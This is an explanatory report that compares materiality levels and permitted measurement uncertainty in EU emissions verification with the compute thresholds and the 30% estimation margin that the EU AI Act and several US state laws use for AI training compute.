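# Materiality thresholds in emissions verification and tolerable error in reported training compute

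## Emissions verification and training compute reporting: the basics

In auditing, materiality is the point at which an error in a report becomes large enough to matter. The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), the European Union's carbon market, sets that point at 5% of reported emissions, or 2% for larger emitters. A report fails if the company leaves errors above that level uncorrected. Lawmakers in the EU and three US states have since attached duties to another quantity that companies calculate themselves, the amount of computation used to train an AI model, but nobody has settled on a comparable percentage for errors in that figure.

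### The EU ETS reporting cycle

Under the EU ETS, the operator of an installation (a fixed site such as a power station or a cement works) calculates how many tonnes of carbon dioxide the site emitted in each calendar year and reports the total. An independent verifier checks the report, and the operator then hands over ("surrenders") one allowance for every tonne. Allowances cost money because the EU limits their number and companies trade them. An operator that reports 100,000 tonnes from a site that emitted 103,000 therefore surrenders 3,000 fewer allowances than it owes.

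The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) sets the rules for the check and supplies most of this subject's vocabulary. The competent authority is the public body that receives the verified report and acts on it. It also approves the operator's monitoring plan, which fixes in advance how the operator will measure and calculate its emissions. The verifier is usually a firm accredited by a national body, though the regulation also allows an individual authorised by another route. The verifier must be independent of both the operator and the competent authority, and must plan its work on the assumption that the report may well contain serious errors.

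A verifier looks for non-conformities and misstatements. The regulation uses "non-conformity" for a departure from the monitoring plan or the site's emissions permit. A misstatement is an omission, misrepresentation or error in the reported data, excluding measurement uncertainty that the rules allow. For example, if an operator's gas meter reads slightly high but within the permitted tolerance, the resulting error in its reported total is not a misstatement.

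The materiality level is the cut-off above which the verifier treats misstatements, alone or combined, as material. A smaller error can also be material if it could change how the competent authority treats the report. The verifier gives an opinion with "reasonable assurance", which the European Commission defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance, expressed positively. This means the verifier states that the report is free from material misstatement, but does not vouch for the exact tonnage.

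### What a FLOP is, and why laws count them

Computers usually store numbers with a fractional part, such as 0.037, as floating-point numbers. The EU's 2024 AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation (FLOP) as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", so multiplying two such numbers is one FLOP. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, using a large body of data. The model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic these adjustments take.

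The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a small language model, with one billion parameters, trained using 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 AI chips. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, training took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that speed, 10,000 of these chips would need about 23 days to perform 10^25 FLOP and about 234 days to perform 10^26. Any error in the assumed speed changes the compute estimate proportionally. Developers have no certified meter for training compute, so they estimate it from chip time or from the size of the model and its data.

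Lawmakers would presumably prefer to regulate models by their abilities, but nobody can list every dangerous or general ability and test for them all before the model exists. Training compute can be known earlier. It also combines model size and the amount of data into one number, which is why the European Commission chose it over separate limits for each.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's research service, give four arguments for the measure:

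- Research on scaling laws has found that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.
- A developer can estimate the figure before training and knows it before release.
- Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets.
- Compute costs money, so a high threshold mostly catches companies with the means to comply.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the first argument has weakened. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. Developers also improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer, which a training total does not count, and by training them on text that other models wrote. Erben and colleagues would therefore use compute thresholds only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, not to track a fixed level of ability. The Commission itself calls training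 compute an imperfect proxy. If compute is a rough guide to capability, an error of a few per cent in the reported figure makes almost no difference to an estimate of how dangerous a model is, but it can still change the model's legal status.

### The compute thresholds as of December 2026

Five rules matter here, and two of them are law but do not yet apply.

| Rule | Threshold | Status above it | Position in early December 2026 |
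|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to be a general-purpose model with systemic risk | In force; the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | Indicatively a general-purpose AI model | Not binding, but the basis for the Commission's enforcement |
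| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier model | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier model | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits start 1 January 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act but left its 10^25 threshold for systemic risk unchanged. The EU adopted the regulation in July 2026. The European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026 and marks no amendment to the threshold. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, none of them to that article. The Commission can still change the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Commission's *Recital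 111*, part of the Act's preamble, calls it an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware change.

A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider (the Act's word for a company that places a model on the EU market under its own name) may argue that the model is an exception, but the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. A provider just under 10^25 may therefore still face the systemic-risk duties, which include evaluating the model, protecting it against cyberattack and reporting serious incidents.

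The 10^23 FLOP criterion is even less strict and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model may be general-purpose below 10^23. The European Commission chose the criterion after a public consultation, having dropped several research models trained with less compute from its reference examples.

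The American laws put the compute threshold in the definition itself, so there is no presumption to contest. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives California's test as a general, adaptable model trained on a broad data set with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. New York used the same threshold from the start, but the version the governor signed on 19 December 2025 also had a cost test, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) puts at more than $100 million of compute. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 replaced that definition with California's, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*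 reports that all three states use 10^26.

The heaviest duties in these states apply to "large frontier developers", which must also have annual revenue above $500 million. For a company with that much revenue, the compute figure alone determines whether a general-purpose model brings it under the law.

The rules differ in which operations they count. For the 10^25 test, the EU counts cumulative training compute, including compute spent on producing synthetic training data unless that data is publicly accessible. For the 10^23 test, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that shape a model after its main run) or other material modification, and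 does not mention synthetic data. One model can therefore have two different totals that are both correct, so a compute auditor would have to know which rule a figure was meant for before calling it wrong.

### Who reports the figure, and who checks it

In the EU, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission from when the model meets the threshold or when the provider knows that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The Commission expects providers to make their first estimate before the main training run begins, so the reported figure may be a forecast, whereas an emissions report always covers a past year. The notification should state the compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider arrived at it. Providers send it to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, through a secure platform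 described on the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 does not have to notify anyone. The Commission expects it only to keep monitoring its compute use during training. A figure close to the threshold, such as 9.6 × 10^24, most needs checking, but it can stay inside the company unless the Commission uses its power to request it. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

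The New York State Senate text does not require developers to report how much compute they used for training. Developers must publish a report for each new frontier model, including its release date, languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and file a statement of their names, addresses, owners and contacts with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may add reporting requirements by regulation. Each developer calculates its own training compute and decides whether it has a frontier model.

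None of this is an independent check like the one an ETS verifier performs. The EU doesn't require one for the compute figure. Illinois comes closest, since it is the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says these audits cover the developer's compliance with the Act. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* covers auditors' access and the reporting, retention and publication of their results, but doesn't mention checking a compute total. An auditor might well look at one anyway. But only large frontier developers must hire an auditor, so a company that puts every one of its models at 9.5 × 10^25 operations faces no audit, and no independent party checks whether the true number was 1.05 × 10^26.

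Erben and colleagues list verification among the matters that still need clarifying. They discuss comparing different estimation methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large chip clusters. These are ways of finding an error, but they don't establish how large an error has to be before anyone should act on it.

Emissions law specifies how much error a verifier may accept in a report, but the compute rules offer little guidance on how much to accept in a FLOP count. The European Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, but that tolerance is for the provider making the estimate and doesn't set a limit for someone checking it. The ETS percentages can't simply be applied to compute either, because the same error has different consequences. An ETS operator owes an allowance for every tonne, so a 3% understatement cuts its bill by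 3% whatever its total emissions. A 3% error in a FLOP count changes nothing for a model far above or below a threshold, but for a model just below one, it can decide whether the duties apply at all.

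## The 5% and 2% materiality levels and how they depend on size

Article 23 of the European Commission's Regulation 2018/2067 sets the 5% and 2% levels for annual emissions reports. The 2% level applies to large installations and to aircraft operators that emit more than 500,000 tonnes of fossil CO2 a year.

A companion regulation on emissions monitoring, 2018/2066, determines which installations count as large (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025). Article 19 sorts installations into three categories by average annual emissions. Category A goes up to 50,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, category B up to 500,000 tonnes, and category C covers everything larger. The materiality level is 2% for category C and 5% for categories A and B, although the monitoring rules treat A and B differently.

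The table converts the percentages into tonnes and euros at an illustrative price of €80 per allowance. The euro amounts are proportional to that price.

| Reported emissions | Category | Materiality level | In tonnes | At €80 per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 tonnes | A | 5% | 2,000 | €160,000 |
| 400,000 tonnes | B | 5% | 20,000 | €1.6 million |
| 500,000 tonnes | B | 5% | 25,000 | €2 million |
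| 510,000 tonnes | C | 2% | 10,200 | €816,000 |
| 5 million tonnes | C | 2% | 100,000 | €8 million |

Operators must correct every misstatement the verifier points out, even those below the materiality level, which applies only to errors they leave uncorrected. If those errors make the report fail, the competent authority must make its own conservative estimate of the emissions and take enforcement action, according to the European Commission's *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2012), guidance on an earlier version of the rules.

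Undetected errors are a bigger problem. A verifier plans its checks to detect misstatements above the materiality level, so the operator of a 5-million-tonne site could underpay by several million euros even if the verifier did its job properly.

### The drop at 500,000 tonnes

A category B installation that reports 500,000 tonnes can have up to 25,000 tonnes of uncorrected error before its report fails the percentage test. An installation just above that size, in category C, can have only about 10,000. The limit then rises with size, but doesn't reach 25,000 again until 1.25 million tonnes. A site that emits a million tonnes a year can therefore have 20,000 tonnes of error, which is less than a site half its size can have.

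An installation's category depends on its past emissions, so an operator can't get the looser level just by lowering this year's figure. Article 19 uses average verified emissions over the previous trading period, which for the current period of 2021 to 2030 means 2013 to 2020. A site that averaged 600,000 tonnes in those years and now reports 300,000 is still in category C, so its level is 2%, or 6,000 tonnes. A site that averaged 450,000 tonnes and now reports 550,000 is still in category B, so its level is 5%, or 27,500 tonnes, which is more than four times the first site's tolerance.

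If the old average is missing or no longer representative, the operator must use a conservative estimate, which could move either site into the other category. The competent authority can also let an operator keep its existing monitoring plan after emissions cross a category limit, provided the operator shows that they had not already crossed it in the past five years and will not cross it again.

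For aircraft operators, Article 23 refers to annual emissions without averaging, so a single year's figure determines the level. Suppose an airline reports 495,000 tonnes but actually emitted 510,000. The error is about 3% of the reported figure, which is within the 5% level but above the 2% one. If the verifier chooses the level from the reported figure, the 5% level applies and the error passes, but only because the error itself kept the reported figure below 500,000 tonnes. Article 23 doesn't specify whether to use the reported or the corrected figure, though a careful verifier would presumably use the corrected one.

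### What the percentage is a percentage of

The EU gives many industrial installations some of their allowances free, roughly in proportion to how much they produce. Operators submit the data for this in separate reports, and Article 23 sets the materiality level for those reports at 5% whatever the size of the installation. The verifier applies the 5% separately to each of these quantities, where they are relevant:

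- the installation's total emissions
- measurable heat, such as piped steam, with imports and the site's own production added together
- waste gases, again with imports and production added together
- the activity level of each "product benchmark sub-installation", individually.

A product benchmark sub-installation is the part of a site that makes a product with an EU benchmark, which is a set number of free allowances per tonne. Its activity level is essentially how much of the product it makes.

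The word "individually" makes the last test much stricter than it looks. If a site reports 900,000 tonnes of cement clinker and 20,000 tonnes of lime, and the lime figure is 2,000 tonnes too high, the error is about 0.2% of the site's combined output but 10% of the lime, so it is material. Measuring the error against lime alone makes sense because the authority calculates the free allowances for lime from the lime figure, and a large, accurate clinker figure doesn't correct them.

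The heat test works the other way, because it divides the error by all the heat a site produces and imports. If a site produces 90 units and imports 10, an error of 3 units in the import figure is 30% of the imports but only 3% of the total, which is below the 5% level.

The total emissions of a category C installation can have two materiality levels, 2% in the annual emissions report and 5% in the free-allocation data. An uncorrected error of 3% in that total would exceed the level only in the annual emissions report.

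Another odd result is that a plant using carbon capture can have a low reported total but still face the 2% level. Article 19 assigns the category on emissions before the operator subtracts any CO2 it has transferred elsewhere, whereas Article 23 takes its percentage from the reported total. A plant that generates 600,000 tonnes year after year and sends 500,000 of them to permanent storage will be in category C, with a level of 2%. If its reported total is the 100,000 tonnes that remain, 2% is only 2,000 tonnes. A 0.5% error in the amount sent to storage would be 2,500 tonnes, which is material.

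Anyone setting a percentage threshold for training compute would also have to choose a denominator. An error in reported fine-tuning compute might be half of the fine-tuning total but less than 1% of the model's total training compute.

### How the level shapes the verifier's work

Under Article 9 of Regulation 2018/2067, the verifier must take the materiality level into account when deciding, before accepting a contract, how much time the job needs. The contract must also allow the verifier to charge for extra time if it finds misstatements or if the operator's data systems turn out to be more complicated than they seemed.

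Article 12 then requires the verifier to analyse the risks, again taking the materiality level into account. The verifier considers how prone each part of the report is to material error ("inherent risk") and how likely the operator's own checks are to miss such an error ("control risk"). Both risks are low at a site that burns one metered fuel and high at a site that burns many kinds of waste and copies its laboratory results into a spreadsheet by hand.

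Under Article 13, a verifier drawing up a sampling plan must consider the materiality level and how much each item contributes to the total when deciding how many invoices, meter readings or laboratory results to trace back to their source. The article doesn't list the materiality level among the factors for testing the operator's internal controls, probably because a control either works or doesn't, regardless of the tonnage.

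The regulation gives no formula for sample size, but a simplified case shows how much the level matters. Suppose the verifier picks reported tonnes at random and looks for the evidence behind each one, and a share *p* of the reported tonnes has none. The chance that *n* picks include no unsupported tonne is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get that chance below 5%, the verifier needs 59 picks if *p* is 5% and 149 if *p* is 2%, so moving from the 5% level to the 2% level takes about two and a half times as many checks.

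The formula doesn't include the size of the site, so a verifier would need the same 59 picks for 40,000 tonnes as for 400,000. In practice, though, larger sites tend to have more fuels, meters and people.

This kind of sampling also can't detect tonnes that the operator left out, only reported tonnes that never existed. This is a serious limitation because leaving tonnes out saves the operator money. Verifiers therefore have to look for omissions in other ways. The regulation requires them to use a site visit to check that the report covers every emission source and every fuel or material that causes emissions, and to compare the operator's data with outside sources.

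The level also affects how much attention each part of a report deserves. Suppose one fuel accounts for 3% of reported emissions. If that entry were entirely made up, the overstatement would be material by itself at the 2% level but not at the 5% level. The verifier can't ignore the fuel in either case, since the true figure might be several times the reported one, but the 2% level gives the verifier more reason to look closely.

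### Levels in other schemes

Most other large emissions schemes also use 5%, but they differ in whether they lower the threshold for large emitters and in what they divide the error by.

| Scheme | Materiality level | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| EU ETS, annual emissions | 5%, or 2% for category C and for aircraft operators above 500,000 tonnes | Total reported emissions |
| EU ETS, free-allocation data | 5% | Each relevant quantity separately |
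| ETS2 | 5%, or 2% above 500,000 tonnes | Total reported emissions |
| CBAM | 5% | Emissions per tonne of each good |
| CORSIA | 5%, or 2% above 500,000 tonnes | Reported emissions from international flights |
| California | 5% | Total reported covered emissions |
| Clean Development Mechanism | From 10% for the smallest projects to 0.5% for the largest | Claimed emission reductions |

ETS2, the EU's second carbon market, covers fuels used mainly in buildings and road transport. Fuel suppliers report the emissions, rather than the people who burn the fuel. Article 43p of the same verification regulation sets the materiality level at 5% for suppliers with annual emissions of up to 500,000 tonnes and 2% for those above. The limit is based on annual emissions instead of a past average, so suppliers near it are in the same position as the airline described above.

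CORSIA, the UN aviation agency's offsetting scheme for international flights, uses the same two levels and dividing line. California's reporting rule uses 5% for companies of every size.

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) puts a carbon price on imports such as steel, cement and fertiliser. Article 5 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2546* (2025) sets a materiality level of 5% for the emissions embedded in each tonne of each good, and a separate 5% level for the matching free-allocation figure. It sets no lower level for large producers.

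Measuring per good catches errors that don't show up in a site-wide total. Suppose a foreign plant emits a million tonnes of CO2 making 400,000 tonnes each of two goods. The first good causes 1.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne and the second causes 1.0. If the operator wrongly moves 40,000 tonnes of CO2 from the first good to the second, the plant's total is still correct. But the reported figure for the first good falls to 1.4 tonnes, an error of about 7%, which is material. An operator that exported the first good to the EU and sold the second at home would have a clear motive to misreport in this way.

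The uniform 5% also means that a large European steelworks can have a stricter level than an equally large foreign competitor. The same verifier may check both, because the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025) lets verifiers accredited for the ETS apply to extend their accreditation to the matching CBAM goods. However, the 2% applies to a plant's total emissions and the 5% to the emissions of each product, so the 5% can be harder to meet for a plant that makes several products.

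The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) has the most detailed scale. It was set up under the Kyoto Protocol to issue credits to projects that cut emissions in developing countries, and in 2011 governments agreed on five levels for it:

| Project | Materiality level |
|---|---|
| Very small ("microscale") | 10% |
| Small-scale | 5% |
| Large-scale, reductions up to 300,000 tonnes a year | 2% |
| Reductions between 300,000 and 500,000 tonnes | 1% |
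| Reductions of 500,000 tonnes or more | 0.5% |

Adding more steps doesn't remove the sudden drops in tolerated error. It halves from 6,000 tonnes to 3,000 as a project passes 300,000 tonnes, then rises to almost 5,000 and halves again as the project passes 500,000.

The CDM percentages are also harder to meet than they look, because they apply to a reduction, which is the difference between two larger numbers. Suppose a project estimates that emissions would have been 1 million tonnes without it, measures 700,000 tonnes with it, and claims a reduction of 300,000 tonnes. A 1% error in the estimate is 10,000 tonnes, or 3.3% of the reduction, which is above the 2% level.

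### Why larger emitters get a lower percentage

Article 23 gives no reason for the lower level, but a possible reason is that the extra checking removes more error at larger sites. Under the simplified sampling above, going from 5% to 2% takes about 90 extra checks at any site. At a 40,000-tonne installation, those checks would reduce the tolerated error by 1,200 tonnes, worth €96,000 at €80 per allowance. At a 5-million-tonne installation, they would reduce it by 150,000 tonnes, worth €12 million. That is 125 times as much, and although a large site is more complicated to check, the difficulty surely increases by less than that.

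The monitoring regulation makes a similar trade-off more explicitly. An operator can avoid some monitoring improvements by showing that their cost would be unreasonable. For improvements such as extra laboratory analyses or more frequent calibration, the authority bases the benefit on 1% of the annual emissions from the fuels or materials concerned. If an improvement affected all the fuels and materials on site, that would be 400 tonnes for the 40,000-tonne installation and 50,000 tonnes for the 5-million-tonne one, so the larger operator would have to accept a much higher cost.

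Where the European Commission has set a single materiality level for companies of all sizes, it has explained why. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025) extended verification to reports on operators' progress on their climate-neutrality plans and to reports on the non-CO2 effects of flying. In both cases the Commission wanted a single level to avoid administrative burden, and for the aviation reports it also cited legal certainty. For CBAM, it weighed the accuracy of the figures against how new and complex the verification work was, and added that it might revise the levels with experience. This reasoning supports 5% as a practical starting point, but not the claim that errors below 5% are harmless.

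The two-level system is open to reasonable objections. A tonne of CO2 does the same damage whoever emits it, yet the 2% level still allows an error of 100,000 tonnes at a 5-million-tonne site, which is more than two 40,000-tonne sites emit in total. The 5% level can also allow large combined errors, even though it applies to smaller sites. If a hundred installations of 400,000 tonnes each understated their emissions by 4%, every error would be below the level, but together they would leave out 1.6 million tonnes. Honest mistakes would partly cancel out across so many sites, but deliberate ones wouldn't, because they would all be in the same direction.

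The drop at 500,000 tonnes is hard to defend and would be easy to avoid with a cap. Article 19 already uses one in defining the minor fuels and materials that need less careful monitoring. For the least important group, the limit is 2% of the site's emissions up to a maximum of 20,000 tonnes, with a floor of 1,000 tonnes for small sites. Similarly, if the materiality level were 5% up to a maximum of 25,000 tonnes, the tolerated error would rise to 25,000 tonnes at a 500,000-tonne site and stay there for larger sites.

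However, the cap would be demanding for the largest emitters. For a 5-million-tonne site, 25,000 tonnes is 0.5%, and the simplified sampling would need 598 checks instead of 149. The cap would also be far smaller than the uncertainty the rules accept in some measurements. When the standard monitoring methods are not feasible or cost too much, Article 22 of the monitoring regulation allows a fall-back method with an overall uncertainty of up to 7.5% for category A installations, 5% for category B and 2.5% for category C, where even the existing 2% materiality level is below the limit.

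## Permitted measurement uncertainty and misstatement

The uncertainty limit for a fall-back method can be looser than the materiality level because the two percentages apply to different things. The uncertainty limit restricts how imprecise an operator's measurements may be, and the competent authority agrees to it in advance. The materiality level applies afterwards, and only to misstatements. Article 3(5) of the verification regulation excludes permitted uncertainty from the definition of misstatement, so a verifier adding up the errors in a report does not count the ordinary imprecision of an approved meter.

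The monitoring regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), expresses uncertainty as a percentage range with 95% confidence. If an operator measures 100,000 tonnes of coal with an uncertainty of 1.5%, there is a 95% chance that the true amount lies between 98,500 and 101,500 tonnes. The range allows for both random scatter and systematic effects, such as a scale that always reads slightly light.

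The European Commission's guidance on uncertainty, *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2021), gives a practical reason for keeping the range narrow, which is that an operator can surrender only N allowances, not "N ± x%". Because of the 95% requirement, an operator also has to double the uncertainty on a manufacturer's data sheet if it is quoted as one standard deviation, which covers about 68% of cases.

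### The uncertainty tiers

The monitoring regulation ranks measurement methods in tiers, and a higher tier means a tighter limit. These are the limits for some common cases:

| What the operator measures | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned | ±7.5% | ±5% | ±2.5% | ±1.5% |
| Gas flared | ±17.5% | ±12.5% | ±7.5% | none |
| Raw material fed into a cement kiln | ±7.5% | ±5% | ±2.5% | none |
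| CO2 measured continuously in the stack | ±10% | ±7.5% | ±5% | ±2.5% |

Category B and C installations normally have to meet the highest tier for their main fuels, while category A installations can use a lower one. The authority can also accept a tier one step lower for category C, and up to two steps lower for the others, if the operator shows that the required tier is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive.

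The limits apply to the whole year's quantity rather than to each reading, which makes them easier to meet when errors are random. If a site receives 100 equal truckloads of coal and weighs each to within 5%, with independent errors, the uncertainty of the total is 5% divided by the square root of 100, or 0.5%. But if all the trucks cross the same badly adjusted weighbridge, the errors don't cancel and the total can be 5% out. The Commission's guidance has separate formulas for the two cases.

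The operator sends the authority evidence that its instruments meet their tiers, although sites with low emissions don't have to submit an uncertainty assessment. The verifier later confirms that the information used in the calculation is valid.

Permitted uncertainty can be large compared with the materiality level. The European Commission gives the example of a category C installation that burns 280,000 tonnes of coal a year and must meet tier 4, so its measurement can be off by 4,200 tonnes of coal. If each tonne of coal releases 2.4 tonnes of CO2, the installation reports 672,000 tonnes of CO2, with a permitted uncertainty of about 10,100 tonnes and a 2% materiality level of about 13,400 tonnes. The two allowances are separate, so true emissions could be about 23,500 tonnes (3.5%) above the reported figure and the report could still pass the 2% materiality test.

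### When uncertainty becomes misstatement

Suppose a category B site burns 100 million cubic metres of gas a year, all measured by one meter, and each cubic metre releases 2 kg of CO2. The operator reports 200,000 tonnes. Tier 4 permits an uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes, and the 5% materiality level is 10,000 tonnes.

To show that the meter meets its tier, the operator can multiply the uncertainty found at calibration by a safety factor, because an instrument usually performs worse on site than in a laboratory. With a calibration result of ±0.6% and a factor of 2, the meter's uncertainty is ±1.2%, which meets tier 4. The operator can use this shortcut only if the meter's environment suits its specifications.

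| What happens | Effect on the reported total | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The meter reads 1.2% low and nobody knows | 2,400 tonnes too low | Permitted uncertainty |
| An engineer fits the meter too close to a bend in the pipe, and its uncertainty rises to ±4% | Up to 8,000 tonnes too low or too high | The 5,000 tonnes beyond the tier limit count as error |
| A clerk leaves out 1 million cubic metres of gas | 2,000 tonnes too low | Misstatement of 2,000 tonnes |

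Article 3(5) excludes only uncertainty that the monitoring regulation permits, so it does not exclude the badly fitted meter's uncertainty above that level. The European Commission's guidance for verifiers applies the same reasoning to equipment that is outside its tier, badly installed or uncalibrated, and treats the excess uncertainty as error. This is cautious, since nobody knows whether the meter actually misread by that much. The departure from the monitoring plan is also a non-conformity.

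The clerk's omission of 2,000 tonnes is the smallest of the three effects and is less than the 3,000 tonnes of permitted uncertainty, but all of it is a misstatement. The tier limit applies to the meter's accuracy, and the meter measured this gas properly. The operator must correct the total even though the omission is far below the materiality level.

The case is harder if the operator knows that its meter reads 1.2% low, perhaps from a calibration in December. The error is within the tier limit, but Article 7 of the monitoring regulation requires operators to ensure that their figures are "neither systematically nor knowingly inaccurate". The operator should therefore correct the year's readings. Permitted uncertainty covers what an operator can't find out about its emissions, which no longer includes a bias it has measured.

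### Missing data

If the gas meter breaks for a week, a tolerance cannot apply because there are no readings. Article 66 of the monitoring regulation requires the operator to fill the gap with a conservative estimate. The European Commission defines this as an estimate based on assumptions that prevent any underestimate of annual emissions. The substitute values must have empirical support or come from an accepted source.

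Under the regulation's formula for continuous measurements in a stack, the operator replaces a missing concentration with the average plus twice the standard deviation. If the average is 200 grams of CO2 per cubic metre and the standard deviation is 10, the operator reports every missing hour at 220 grams, 10% above average. With 5% of the year's hours missing and a steady gas flow, the reported annual total rises by about 0.5%. The operator pays for those extra tonnes, so it has a reason to keep the instrument running.

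Under Article 18 of the verification regulation, if the operator filled a data gap using a method from its approved monitoring plan, the verifier checks that the method suited the situation and that the operator applied it correctly. If the operator needed a different method and couldn't get it approved in time, the verifier checks that the method doesn't underestimate emissions or cause a material misstatement. The verifier also checks whether the operator's controls are good enough to prevent such gaps.

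Measurement uncertainty can favour either side, and the rules permit it within limits. They always resolve missing data against the operator, because otherwise a broken meter could cost the operator less than a working one.

### The 30% margin in the AI guidelines

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI let a provider estimate training compute by any method if, in the provider's best judgement, the result is accurate "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The provider should also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties.

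Because the 30% margin is "overall", one part of the estimate can have a much larger error. Suppose a provider knows 90% of its total to within 10% and the remaining 10% only to within a factor of two. Even if both errors go the same way, the total is at most 19% too low.

The Commission's 30% margin is also a percentage "of the reported estimate", so for a reported 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure should lie between 3.5 and 6.5 × 10^25. Basing the margin on the true figure instead would raise the range to about 3.8 to 7.1 × 10^25.

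"Best judgement" is the loosest part of the requirement because it specifies no confidence level. A provider that thinks its figure is probably within 30% and one that is 95% sure it is could both claim to comply.

The European Commission says the 30% margin is there because precise estimates are hard to get, for example before training has finished. In 23 comparisons that Erben and colleagues cite, the two standard ways of estimating compute differed by a factor of about 1.4, so the margin may be less generous than it looks.

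The AI Office's earlier *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, from April 2025, proposed presuming approximations valid if they changed the final result by less than 5%. Its section on estimating compute had no 30% margin, but it did allow "reasonable estimates" of the compute behind synthetic data when a provider couldn't practically get precise information.

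The draft's 5% tolerance applied to the effect of a shortcut, such as ignoring a minor type of calculation, whereas the 30% tolerance applies to the accuracy of the whole estimate. The Commission therefore did not make the same tolerance six times looser. A provider could have used only valid shortcuts and still been off by 20% because it misjudged how fast its chips ran. The draft also did not make clear whether the 5% limit applied to each shortcut or to all of them combined. Four shortcuts that each lowered the result by 4% would together have lowered it by about 15%.

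The Commission also changed the compute figure that providers have to estimate before training, from the main training run (pre-training) in the draft to the cumulative total in the final guidelines. That total includes later stages that the provider may not have planned in detail, which probably explains some of the increase in permitted error.

The margin appears unchanged in 2026. The publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates them to 18 July 2025 and lists no later edition. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July, dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, which could suggest a new version, but it describes the same 10^23 FLOP criterion.

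The AI Office has since published answers to frequently asked questions about the rules. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports no change to the margin in those answers. According to CADE, the AI Office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers if those discussions fail. Disagreements about what the 30% covers may therefore be resolved privately, with no published decision for other providers to follow.

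### Whether the margin is permitted uncertainty

There is a good case for treating the 30% like an uncertainty tier. Both set a standard for the method and allow for a careful company's figure to differ from the true value. The duty to document uncertainties resembles the ETS operator's uncertainty assessment. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so it would be odd for it to accept a provider's method and then treat an honest estimate as false reporting because it turned out to be 20% too low.

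The case against is that nobody has permitted any uncertainty in the ETS sense. An ETS operator must get its method approved and show that its instruments meet a numerical uncertainty limit at 95% confidence, whereas an AI provider chooses its own method and judges its own accuracy. The guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what the AI Act means, and the Act's threshold has no margin. The guidelines also don't define misstatement, so they have no clause like Article 3(5) that would keep a 20% shortfall from counting as one.

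The margin also covers forecasts, which emissions tiers do not. If a provider plans 60 days of training and then trains for 75 days at the same rate, its forecast is 20% below the actual total because the plan changed, not because of a measurement error. Once the run is over, the provider knows how long it lasted, so the original reason for tolerating the difference no longer applies. The guidelines expect providers to monitor their actual compute use during and after training, so the margin shouldn't cover an old forecast indefinitely.

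The 30% margin is best understood as a weak form of permitted uncertainty. It sets how accurate a provider's estimate has to be, but the provider decides whether it has met that standard. A compute auditor could accept the margin and still ask for the evidence behind that decision. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers keep records of their chip clusters, training time, measured utilisation and model architecture, which would let an auditor repeat the calculation.

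### Why it is not a materiality level

Unlike a materiality level, the 30% margin does not define when a report fails, and it is not an instruction for auditors to accept a figure with a known mistake.

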